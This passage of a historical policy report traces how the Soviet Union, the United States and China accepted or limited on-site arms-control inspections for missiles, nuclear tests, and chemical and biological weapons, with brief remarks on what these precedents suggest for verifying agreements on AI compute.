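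The Votkinsk plant in the Urals had assembled the SS-20, the main Soviet missile banned by the treaty, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The resident American monitors had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant disguised as an SS-25. One stage of the SS-25 was within six inches of being identical to its SS-20 counterpart. General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the American inspection agency, remarked in *The INF Treaty* that his inspectors were "poking around a Soviet ICBM" to verify a treaty on shorter-range weapons. This access went well beyond anything he had known as an army attaché in Moscow.

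Access also grew in practice. Soviet officials first told the Americans that they never took the SS-20 out of its climate-controlled canister because the missile became unstable. Eventually they took one out, separated its two stages and let the inspectors measure and weigh them with American equipment. At the Kapustin Yar test range, several inspectors stepped inside a missile canister to get out of the rain. Lajoie recalled that four years earlier he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of the range.

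Gorbachev made reciprocity a condition of admitting inspectors. Soviet inspectors took up a matching post at Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that his side had insisted on access to the plant and that the Americans had "eventually" agreed.

### Test sites and long-range missiles, 1988–1991

The Soviet Union opened test sites the same summer, even though testing had not halted as Gorbachev had demanded in 1985. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The two countries were trying out ways to verify compliance with a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not ratified, which limited weapon tests to 150 kilotons.

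The Americans favored a method of measuring a test's yield that required access to the site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole close to the explosive, and instruments recorded how fast the shock wave crushed it from the bottom up. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gave an estimate of the yield. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols that allowed these measurements at tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and site inspections above 35. Both of the test treaties from the 1970s then came into force.

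Long-range missiles were a harder case for inspection because the two sides meant to keep most of them. INF inspectors looked mainly at weapons awaiting destruction, whereas START I inspectors would examine the forces on which each country's survival was supposed to depend. Soviet officers seem to have found the INF inspections reassuring. In August 1988 Colonel Shabalin, Medvedev's deputy, told the Soviet news agency TASS that the inspections had been highly effective and could be used for strategic weapons in the future.

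Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START I in July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Inspectors could visit declared bases at short notice and check how many warheads a deployed missile carried. Resident monitors would stay at Votkinsk and also watch two more plants, one in Ukraine and one in Utah. Both sides agreed to exchange missile test data and, with a few exceptions, to stop encrypting it. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, before the treaty came into force, leaving the inspections to its successor states.

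### Why Moscow changed its answer

Judging by the timing, Gorbachev is the most obvious explanation for the change. Within nine months of taking office he had offered inspections at test sites, and within eighteen his government had accepted them at military exercises. His predecessors had faced many of the same pressures without doing either. But he also had support within the leadership. When the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, decided in February 1987 to drop the package, all the members present spoke in favor, including a defense minister who later criticized the treaty. Gorbachev said in 2012 that a group of senior defense and defense-industry officials had reached a consensus before the Politburo approved the treaty. He had some reason to spread the responsibility, since many officers resented the terms, especially the loss of 239 new SS-23 missiles, which Moscow said had too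 short a range for the treaty to cover.

The best-documented reason Moscow wanted an INF treaty is its fear of the Pershing II. Soviet officials put the missile's flight time from West Germany at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20 (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021, *The INF Treaty of 1987*). Gorbachev compared the missiles to a pistol held to his country's head. This fear helps explain why the Soviet military supported a treaty under which it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. But fear alone does not explain why Moscow changed its position on inspection, since the Soviet leadership at the time walked out of the talks when the first Pershing IIs arrived in late 1983.

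The other American program that worried Moscow was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defense plan. Time magazine suggested that fear of SDI lay behind the 1985 test-site offer, because a test ban would have stopped SDI's work on weapons powered by nuclear explosions. This explanation fits the first offer better than the later ones, because in 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for an INF treaty and then offered more inspection.

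The archival record most strongly supports the explanation that Moscow wanted a treaty. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum in favor of breaking up the arms-control package. He argued mainly from American politics, saying that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, that hardliners were strong in the administration, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. Yakovlev added that the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage the image of Gorbachev's reforms in Europe unless some good news offset it. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, made much the same case to the Politburo the next day.

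Yakovlev was writing about the package, so his memorandum is only indirect evidence on inspection, but his reasoning easily applies to inspection too. American governments had been asking for inspectors for more than thirty years, and accepting them removed the objection that Reagan's officials raised most often. Gorbachev also hoped to sign a START treaty in 1988 that would halve long-range arsenals, and a working inspection system would have made the treaty easier to defend in Washington.

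Economic strain hardly appears in the National Security Archive's account of the 1987 deliberations. That proves little, since leaders may not have needed to remind one another of it, and the longer record is more informative. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought that Moscow might seriously want to shift resources from arms to consumer goods. In 1962 Thompson suspected that Khrushchev could not meet his economic plan without disarmament. If they were right, Moscow had kept firm limits on inspection for decades despite economic pressure. That pressure probably strengthened Gorbachev's interest in arms cuts without determining what he would let inspectors see.

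Inspectors also had less to reveal by the 1980s. Khrushchev had a small missile force and was anxious to hide its weakness, even though he told Thompson that the Americans knew where its bases were. Gorbachev had a large force, and American satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for a quarter of a century. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a visit to a missile base probably now gave the United States less information it could use in a conflict. This reason does not appear in any of the documents from 1987, and it cannot explain the timing, because Leonid Brezhnev was in the same position in the 1970s and never admitted Americans to a missile base. But it does help explain how Gorbachev could offer so much access without affecting Soviet security. Yakovlev had said that the concessions he recommended would not affect it.

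## How Washington demanded inspections and limited them at home

For most of the Cold War, American officials could demand inspections without preparing to host any, because the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. Once Gorbachev began accepting them in 1987, the agencies and companies that kept American secrets had to consider what a foreign team would see at their sites. Several objected, and over the following years their objections narrowed what the United States was willing to offer.

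### The 1987 reversal

In March 1987 the Reagan administration proposed an inspection system for the INF Treaty that would apply equally to American and Soviet sites, and Moscow unexpectedly accepted it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S*, officials said privately that 200 Soviet inspectors would take up posts at 6 to 14 American missile plants and depots. Each side could also visit any other site it suspected, and refusing a visit would violate the treaty. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, thought the exchange favored the United States because American society was already so open that the Soviet Union had less to learn from inspections. Secretary of State George Shultz was more cautious, saying that verification was easy to talk about but "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter."

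By early August, Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, was telling reporters that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories had divided the intelligence agencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reported that some officials wanted exemptions. On 24 August, officials disclosed that Reagan had approved a much narrower plan.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy, which builds nuclear warheads, wanted no challenge inspections where a visitor might see intelligence equipment or weapons technology. Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet teams near their own sensitive bases. A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall."

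Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, recalled in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that his colleagues kept imagining new ways the Soviets could cheat and writing new inspection rights to prevent them. Their proposal eventually would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to a Kellogg's cereal factory to check for missile production. A White House aide called this the "Fruit Loops problem."

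Dewey (1987) listed the changes in *The Verification Issue* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. The table compares the two American proposals with the final treaty.

| Form of access | March 1987 proposal | August 1987 proposal | Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites under suspicion | Yes, with no right of refusal | No | No |
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | More than 10 a year | A handful of preselected sites, for 5 to 10 years after the missiles were gone | Listed sites, for 13 years |
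| Resident monitors | At 6 to 14 American facilities | None | At one plant in each country |

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main reason for the change was opposition from the intelligence agencies and European allies. A secondary reason, which the White House used to defend the change, was that Moscow had agreed in July to give up these missiles everywhere. Earlier plans would have let each side keep 100 warheads, so inspectors would have had to count what the factories produced. A single missile found anywhere would prove a violation of a complete ban, which is a sound argument for fewer inspections.

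Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, was equally frank in a December speech, which appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of guaranteeing that Moscow had not hidden a missile, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in American interests. He accepted the remaining doubt because the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles or train crews to use them without the United States noticing. In practice, Nitze was applying something very close to the "adequate" verification standard of the 1970s, which the administration had earlier rejected in favor of what it called "effective" verification.

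Conservatives were angry. Senator Orrin Hatch, usually a Reagan ally, predicted an outcry for stronger measures, and James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new plan did not guarantee against cheating. Some supporters of arms control regretted losing a precedent for strict verification. Thomas Halsted, a former official of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the government had oversold inspection from the start. He argued in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that if inspectors found nothing at a suspicious site, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence.

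In the autumn, American negotiators realized how closely the banned SS-20 resembled the permitted SS-25, and they revived part of the March proposal by again asking to post monitors at the Soviet plant. Moscow asked in return to monitor American factories that made cruise missiles, including sea-launched ones that the treaty did not cover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Believed Near on Missile Plant Inspection*. The Soviet monitors eventually went to the rocket plant in Utah instead. Washington accepted resident inspectors when it needed to monitor a particular Soviet factory and could choose which of its own sites to offer in exchange. It did not revive the right to visit suspected sites elsewhere.

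The episode also makes earlier American demands harder to interpret. Time reported that some hard-liners had favored strict inspection to make Moscow reject the treaty. Others seem to have supported it sincerely without working out what reciprocity would require. In either case, a proposal the other side is expected to refuse is weak evidence of what the government making it would accept.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

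Washington had made an even broader offer in the talks on banning chemical weapons. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have required every state to open all its military and government-controlled facilities to international inspectors at short notice. An account on vLex, a legal database, calls this an "open invitation" scheme, but it became better known by the phrase "anywhere, any time, with no right of refusal," which the U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection* describes as ominous. The draft would probably have exposed more Soviet industry than American, because the Soviet state controlled almost every factory while private companies owned most American chemical plants.

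Moscow dismissed the draft at first. On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted mandatory challenge inspections without a right of refusal, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Eighteen days later, American officials disclosed their retreat on missile inspections.

The retreat on chemical inspections took longer. After a prolonged review, the Bush administration, which took office in 1989, still had no position on challenge inspections that its diplomats could negotiate. A paper from about that time in the Meselson Archive, the collected papers of the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, called progress on the issue "essentially nil." In a 1991 note, also from the Meselson Archive (2025), a speaker blamed the delay on American reluctance to stick to the 1984 proposal.

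Later that year the United States gave up the demand. Spring (1992) wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* that the administration had called inspections at any time and place unrealistic. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* credits this concession, together with Bush's promise to destroy all American chemical weapons, with speeding up the talks. The final treaty kept challenge inspections but let the host country negotiate how much inspectors would see.

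Mock inspections in the United States had given officials reason to worry. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) describes some that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had analyzed. In one, a team took samples only from outside a rocket propellant plant, but chemical analysis revealed classified ingredients. At a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana in 1990, a company engineer who did not know the plant joined the inspection team and tried to spy. He worked out some of the plant's trade secrets by looking around and reading its records.

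Executive branch officials replied that these trials made spying easier than it would be in practice. The Monsanto engineer had spent two and a half days doing nothing but spying, with little supervision. Managed access would also protect secrets inside a site. But the host could not stop a challenge team from taking soil and air samples at the perimeter, so the Livermore result remained a concern. The committee expected the United States to lose some secrets in this way, but thought the government was taking reasonable precautions. It noted that earlier arms control inspections had apparently caused no serious loss of classified information.

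The Defense Department had by then held at least 118 exercises and mock inspections at its own and its contractors' sites. Even so, officials told the committee that access to parts of certain American facilities would be "unacceptable" on national security grounds. They promised to refuse entry only as a last resort and to offer inspectors another way to settle their doubts.

The resistance in Congress came from senators who doubted that the treaty was verifiable or constitutional. At a hearing in April 1997, recorded in FAS's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an opponent also warned of new burdens on American business. The big chemical companies did not lead the opposition. Their trade association had helped write the treaty's confidentiality rules, and they seemed willing to bear the costs as long as foreign competitors bore them too. Many smaller firms, including makers of paint, cars and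 food, did not yet know that the treaty would affect them.

The Senate approved the treaty later that month by 74 votes to 26, but attached 28 conditions. According to Vote Smart, which tracks legislation, one condition forbade sending samples collected in the United States to other countries for analysis. Congress then passed an implementing law that repeated the ban on exporting samples and allowed the president to block a challenge inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that supporters of the treaty called these provisions "treaty-breaking" and lobbied to change them.

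The rule on samples addressed the weakness that Livermore had found, since a foreign laboratory could test for much more than chemical weapons. But it also kept the OPCW from having an American sample checked at an independent laboratory abroad. If every member did the same, a state suspected of cheating could keep all the evidence on its own territory.

The presidential veto was a larger departure from the treaty. The American law lets the president alone stop an inspection in the United States. Under the treaty, at least 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's executive council must vote against an inspection to stop it, because American diplomats had opposed giving other governments an easy way to block a challenge inspection. They argued that managed access was enough protection against abusive requests.

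The same Senate resolution was much stricter about other countries. The U.S. Senate (1997) declared that the treaty served American interests only if every member complied strictly, and required the president to report what he had done to start challenge inspections of violators. In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), President Clinton welcomed the vote and promised to implement the conditions, which had secured the support of senators from both parties. No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2024, so it is unknown whether a president would use the veto, but its existence alone gives other governments an argument for claiming the same right.

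### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

In 1995 the members of the 1972 ban on biological weapons began negotiating an inspection system for it. American officials were already skeptical. In 1991 Ronald Lehman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the government knew of no way to make the ban "effectively verifiable," according to a report kept by FAS. Unlike in the missile and chemical talks, Washington had not started by offering to open everything to inspectors.

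By 2001 the negotiators had a 218-page draft protocol that combined declarations with visits to declared sites. On 25 July Ambassador Donald Mahley announced that the United States would not support it, even with changes. His first reason, in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was the number of places to watch. Almost any sizable biology laboratory or plant could do some weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. States would declare a nearly random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of the declared ones. Most visits would be in countries unlikely to be making biological weapons.

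Mahley also said that Washington had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce reliable information. Yet visits would put legitimate secrets at risk. The United States had the largest biodefense program of any country that had described one, and declaring all of it could show an attacker where its defenses were weak. At a private plant, a competitor might infer from total production capacity alone how large a market the owner expected. The draft let companies hide such details, but Mahley feared that hiding too much would make an innocent plant look guilty.

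He was therefore defending the interests of the biodefense agencies and of drug and biotechnology companies. He added that parts of the text would make Senate approval unlikely, and that some other governments wanted to use the protocol to weaken export controls.

One can object to the decision on the grounds that Washington had helped create the weaknesses it complained about. Mahley acknowledged that the biodefense provisions included elements the United States had demanded, but he objected that gaps in the declarations would let a violator hide work in places it did not have to declare. Closing those gaps would have required the United States to declare more of its own program, which he said would create an "unbearable" risk. A government can reasonably reject both the limited declarations and the fuller ones, but then its own secrecy is part of the reason no acceptable version exists.

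His technical argument was still serious. It is consistent with the view of Vaynman and Volpe, who put biotechnology in their "dead zone." It would apply less to the largest AI data centers, which are few and conspicuous, than to small clusters of chips. His point about production capacity applies to AI more easily, because competitors could also learn about a company's plans from a count of its chips.

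### The national security exclusion in nuclear safeguards

Although the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require it, the United States offered to open its civil nuclear plants to the IAEA, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. In 1998 it signed a version of the Additional Protocol.

The American version of the protocol largely follows the standard text but adds a national security exclusion. Washington can refuse to apply the protocol wherever doing so would give inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance, or to related places and information. It can also use managed access near such activities. The exclusion mainly protects Defense and Energy Department sites, including the weapons laboratories. When the Senate approved the protocol in 2004, it required the president to certify that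 rules for using the exclusion and assessments of vulnerable sites would be ready. The protocol took effect in 2009.

The case for the exclusion is that the United States openly has nuclear weapons, so keeping inspectors away from its weapons sites leaves no question about its compliance open. Critics of the treaty's two tiers can answer that states without nuclear weapons have no such exclusion. Those states may use managed access at a military base, but they still have to resolve the inspectors' question.

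Under the exclusion, the United States accepts inspection broadly but keeps the right to exempt its most sensitive sites, a legal form that American agencies and the Senate have found acceptable. An AI agreement could copy this form for ordinary commercial data centers. It would not work for an agreement meant to cover military compute, because the machines the other side wanted to check would be exempt.

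### The unratified test ban

The United States was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Approval needed 67. Péczeli and Goodwin (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*, record that Senate committees had begun their hearings only a week earlier. Lawrence Scheinman, a nonproliferation scholar writing in about 2003, blamed the Clinton administration for failing to organize a campaign while conservative Republicans won over undecided colleagues.

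On technical grounds, opponents mainly doubted that the United States could keep its warheads safe and reliable without test explosions and that monitors would detect very small foreign tests. Some also feared that weapons scientists would lose their skills. Clinton had already tried to address these concerns by promising to fund research on the existing warheads, maintain the weapons laboratories and keep the ability to resume testing.

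Supporters answered that the United States had mostly used tests to develop new weapons, not to check old ones. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences reported that no one had ever identified a need to test stockpiled weapons at regular intervals.

The vote is better evidence of how much certainty senators wanted about other countries, and how much they valued the freedom to test, than of a fear of being inspected. None of the objections was mainly about foreign inspectors on American soil, and the United States had already let Soviet scientists measure an explosion in Nevada in 1988.

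President George W. Bush opposed the treaty. His administration kept paying for the treaty's global sensor network but refused to fund or take part in preparations for on-site inspections. Officials explained that the network added to what American intelligence could detect on its own, whereas inspections could take place only under a treaty they did not support.

This was consistent, since the sensors were already producing data and no inspector could visit anyone until the treaty came into force. But it held back inspections, the part of the system that could best settle the senators' doubts about small tests. The treaty requires its verification system to be working when it comes into force, so any delay in preparing inspections could become another obstacle to the ban. Scheinman added that a country outside the treaty was in a weak position to urge others to join.

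In 2020 Péczeli and Goodwin found that the United States was still observing a moratorium on nuclear explosions and helping to pay for the monitoring network, and they saw no sign that the Senate dispute would end. The country was getting much of the treaty's information about other countries without being obliged to admit the treaty's inspectors.

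## What China fought for in the test-ban negotiations, 1994–1996

China helped write the test ban's inspection rules and wanted inspections to be rare and hard to start. The talks opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that decides by consensus. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a 1998 report by Zou Yunhua for Stanford University's research center CISAC, they were the first important multilateral disarmament talks in which China took part from beginning to end. China kept testing nuclear weapons until July 1996, a few weeks before the talks finished.

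### Inspection as a last resort

The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, because some traces of an underground explosion soon disappear. In 1995 it proposed that a limited first inspection should go ahead unless two-thirds of the treaty's executive council voted to stop it. Negotiators called this a "red light" procedure. Under a "green light" procedure, the council would have to vote to approve an inspection before it could begin.

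China wanted inspections to require a "green-light" vote, meaning a council vote to go ahead, and it wanted the process before that vote to be slow. *Unfinished Business*, Johnson's (2009) history of the talks, describes the plan that Chinese diplomats proposed in September 1995. Under the plan, up to three days of compulsory consultation would be followed by up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. Inspectors could then stay for 15 days and, if doubts remained, return for up to 30 more. Two-thirds of the council would have to approve each phase.

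Inspectors would have lost evidence under this timetable. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground test, loses half its radioactivity every five days. About 4 percent would remain after 24 days, compared with about 44 percent after six days. Argon-37 decays more slowly, and about 62 percent of it would remain after 24 days. Pakistan, which sided with China on most inspection questions, argued that a well-hidden test would release very little gas anyway.

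China also wanted to restrict the evidence that a state could use to request an inspection. It would accept data that every member could see from the treaty's own sensor network, but not data from national technical means. The American delegation wanted to use anything it had, including intercepted communications and reports from human sources, and warned that the Senate would reject a treaty without this right. Some delegates tried to avoid the dispute by writing "any other information" instead. In September 1995 the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, rejected that wording too.

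Other countries shared some of these positions. India also wanted compulsory consultation and a green-light vote. Israel, which sided with the United States on most other issues, asked for ten days of consultation and the right to keep inspectors out of sensitive facilities, because it feared that its neighbors would demand visits to its Dimona nuclear site. Russia wanted inspections to require approval by two-thirds of the council, but it wanted the council to decide within seven days of the request.

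### Why these rules suited Beijing

Sha mainly argued that letting the few states with the best satellites and listening posts trigger inspections would put most members in "an extremely unequal position," according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). A government with many satellites could choose which suspicious sites to report and stay silent about its friends. Governments with few satellites could not check its accusations or easily make their own.

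In 1993 American personnel, with Saudi help, searched a Chinese cargo ship, the Yin He, after an accusation that it was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. They found none. Chinese officials alluded to the incident several times during the test-ban talks. Early in 1996 American media also accused China, India, Pakistan and Russia of suspicious nuclear activities, apparently on the basis of American intelligence. Johnson (1996), in *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*, notes that nobody publicly corroborated these stories, which strengthened China's case that such intelligence was biased. But some of it was accurate, including reports in December 1995 that India was preparing a nuclear test.

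The equality argument explains some of China's other proposals. To make up for its lack of satellites, China wanted the treaty organization to have its own satellite sensors, along with about 60 ground stations to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive. A British expert calculated that 18 of them would cost $2.7 billion. China said that sensors on 45 planned commercial satellites would be enough and would cost about $50 million.

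But China also opposed detectors for radioactive gases and closer monitoring of its test site at Lop Nor, although all members would have shared the data equally. Its diplomats said that other instruments could already detect tests in the atmosphere, and that the network would monitor Lop Nor more closely than the global average. That average was a poor standard for one of the few places where a government was still testing nuclear weapons. China probably also wanted to limit what anyone could learn about its tests, whoever owned the instruments.

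### The argument over four votes

On 28 May 1996 the Dutch chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, circulated a complete draft treaty. It required the council to approve an inspection, but only by a simple majority. He explained that an inspection would then carry the authority of the council, not just that of the state that had asked for it (United Nations, *Disarmament Conference Hears Statements on New Draft Text of Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). The Americans said they could accept this, but Sha said China could not.

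On 6 June Sha gave up another Chinese demand, the right to use nuclear explosions in civil engineering, in return for a possible later review. In the same speech he insisted that sending inspectors was a matter of substance and so should need the approval of at least two-thirds of the council. Johnson suggested at the time that China might have held on to peaceful explosions as a "smokescreen," so that it could make a show of giving them up and concede less on inspections. The timing fits this, but China had also found almost no support for such explosions and may have accepted defeat.

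A week later Mark Moher, the Canadian diplomat moderating the inspection talks, told the Conference on Disarmament that he was increasingly concerned about how much remained to be settled by the 28 June deadline. Ramaker kept the simple majority in the text he issued that day, and Sha repeated that China would be unable to sign.

The two sides settled the matter privately. Two-thirds of the 51-member council would have been 34 votes. Sha found out that Britain, France and Russia would accept three-fifths, then took that figure to the Americans, who agreed to 30 votes. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, did not share China's fear that the United States and its allies would outvote it. But India had already rejected the treaty, and the United States did not want China to do the same. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996) records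 that Ramaker proposed the change on 9 August. It was the only substantive amendment to his June text.

The treaty gives North America and Western Europe ten seats on the council, Eastern Europe seven and Latin America nine, 26 in all. With a simple majority of 26, those regions could have sent inspectors to China without a vote from Asia or Africa, whereas a threshold of 30 meant they would need at least four more votes. Johnson reports that China had counted the seats and saw 30 as the minimum that would force the United States to persuade governments beyond its allies.

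The threshold also means that 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Under the chemical weapons ban, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Egypt objected to departing from that approach, saying that inspections should proceed on request unless someone showed the request to be baseless.

### From request to inspection

The treaty text (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) sets a fast timetable for inspections. Only a member state can request one, and it must submit evidence from the sensor network, national technical means or both. The state must have gathered any national evidence in keeping with generally recognized principles of international law, a condition negotiators understood to rule out espionage.

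The head of the treaty organization passes the request to the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. Meanwhile the staff prepare an inspection team. Once the request is received, the council must vote within 96 hours and the team must reach the country within six days.

Inspectors begin with the least intrusive methods, such as flying over the area, looking for disturbed ground, measuring radioactivity and listening for aftershocks. They send the council a progress report within 25 days of its approving the inspection. They can then go on to more intrusive methods unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. Drilling needs a separate majority vote in favor. American negotiators considered drilling the only way to get conclusive proof, because it can bring up radioactive material from the explosion. The inspection can last up to 60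 days, and the council can extend it by up to 70 more.

Managed access works much as it does under the chemical weapons ban, but the inspected state can also declare restricted sites. Each can cover up to four square kilometers, and together they can cover up to 50 square kilometers, or 5 percent of the largest area inspectors may search. Russia had pressed in May 1996 for broader powers to exclude inspectors, and American officials objected that a state could then declare any suspected site sensitive and close it.

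Inspectors collect facts, and the member governments decide whether a state has broken the treaty. If the council finds an inspection request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay the costs.

### What China won and gave up

| Issue | China's position in 1995 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a request | International sensors only | International sensors, lawfully gathered national data, or both |
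| Time before inspectors arrive | Up to three days of consultation, then up to three weeks | Six days |
| Approval | Two-thirds of the council for each phase | 30 of 51 votes, once |
| Length of an inspection | 15 days, then up to 30 more | 60 days, then up to 70 more |
| Types of sensor | Satellites and pulse detectors, but no gas detectors | No satellites or pulse detectors, but gas detectors at 40 stations |

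China got the approval vote it wanted but lost on most other points. The 72 hours allowed for an explanation resemble the consultation it had asked for, but they add no delay because the council and the inspectors keep working. Accepting a single vote was an even larger concession. Once 30 members had approved an inspection, China would need 26 votes to end it early, whereas its own plan would have given it a second chance to block the more intrusive phase.

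China accepted the use of evidence from national technical means, which Sha had called "unreasonable and unjustifiable." It got the legal condition and a statement on the record from Ramaker that verification should rest on objective information and respect sovereignty, though the statement mostly repeated safeguards already in the text.

Zou confirms that Beijing was "not entirely satisfied" with the treaty. China held out longest on two matters, the abuse of inspections and the requirement that every state capable of a nuclear test join before the treaty takes effect. According to Zou, China signed because its leaders gave priority to economic development and wanted a peaceful international environment for it. They also believed that China already had an effective nuclear force for self-defense, and they wanted to keep up with a world moving toward arms control.

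This explanation is flattering to the government and includes less about the test program. China tested nuclear weapons on 8 June and 29 July 1996 and began its moratorium on 30 July. Johnson had described the program as close to completion. A government gives up much less by accepting a ban once it has finished its tests, which may explain why China could compromise in August on points that Sha had called unacceptable the year before.

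China's second demand, which Russia and Britain shared, has kept the inspection rules from taking effect. China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research center, points out that inspectors therefore cannot examine any allegation of testing, so they could not help in the 2026 dispute over an alleged Chinese test. The treaty organization has nevertheless practiced inspections in field exercises. According to the Open Nuclear Network (2024), it has given far less attention to consultation and clarification, the step China wanted to make compulsory.

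### The sensors China agreed to host

Negotiators found it much easier to agree on seismic sensors, partly because the Group of Scientific Experts, working under the Geneva conference and its predecessor, had been designing and testing an international exchange of earthquake data since 1976. In January 1995 the group began its third large trial, in which stations around the world sent data to a single center in Virginia. By the end of the year 41 primary and 76 auxiliary stations were taking part. The trial showed that such a network could detect explosions of at least one kiloton, though it located them more accurately in some regions than in others.

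The final treaty provided for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, close to the design the group had tested. Critics complained that the group's narrow mandate had kept its scientists away from political questions, but the mandate also let them build a working system before governments had agreed on a ban. No one had tested inspections in a comparable way. Experts agreed in December 1994 on what traces inspectors should look for, but governments left the question of who could send inspectors until the final year.

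China agreed to host 11 monitoring stations. The first to meet the treaty organization's technical standards was a radioactivity station in Lanzhou, certified on 16 December 2016, more than 20 years after China signed. The station picked up radioactivity from the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, so it had been working for years before it was certified. The CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) reports that five other Chinese stations were regularly sending data by the time Lanzhou was certified. China began the certification of two auxiliary seismic stations only in 2025, according to the Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025).

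These stations avoid most of what China disliked about inspections. Governments fixed their locations in advance, so a rival cannot move them to a site it wants to examine. Chinese staff can run them, as a provincial disease control agency does in Lanzhou, and every member can see the same data. China still took decades to bring them into full operation.

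## Where China admits inspectors and where it refuses them

China says it has received more chemical weapons inspections than any other country. It has also offered the IAEA access to some of its civil nuclear plants. But it does not disclose how many nuclear warheads it has and has never agreed to let foreign inspectors count them.

### Chemical plants

OPCW inspectors had carried out 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the government white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The total is high partly because China has the world's largest chemical industry and has declared more industrial sites than any other member. China's delegation to the OPCW (2025) says that China pays over 20 percent of the organization's budget, the second-largest share.

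China's annual report for 2015 on the chemical weapons ban, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, records 429 inspections up to then, of which 100 concerned chemical weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. Of the 36 inspections in 2015, seven were at sites handling chemicals on the treaty's second list, which covers weapon ingredients with limited civilian uses. Inspectors took and analysed samples during one of these. Since then, China has received about 30 inspections a year.

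These visits show that Chinese ministries and companies can host foreign inspectors routinely, even at plants with commercial secrets. They provide less evidence about military sites, because China has never had to decide whether to accept a challenge inspection.

China sometimes asks for more verification than it gets. In March 2026 China's delegation to the OPCW (2026) called for closer monitoring of how Japan destroys the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. Japan has missed four deadlines for this work, and closer monitoring would mostly expose its delays. China also supports a binding inspection system for the ban on biological weapons, like the one the United States rejected in 2001. China may be sincere, but it risks little by supporting such a system while the United States remains opposed.

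### Civil nuclear plants and plutonium

In 1985 China was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers with no civil nuclear plants under safeguards. That year its delegate surprised the IAEA's annual conference by offering to open some of its civil plants to inspection, as the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported. The resulting agreement took effect in 1989. China's version of the Additional Protocol took effect in March 2002, seven years before the American one.

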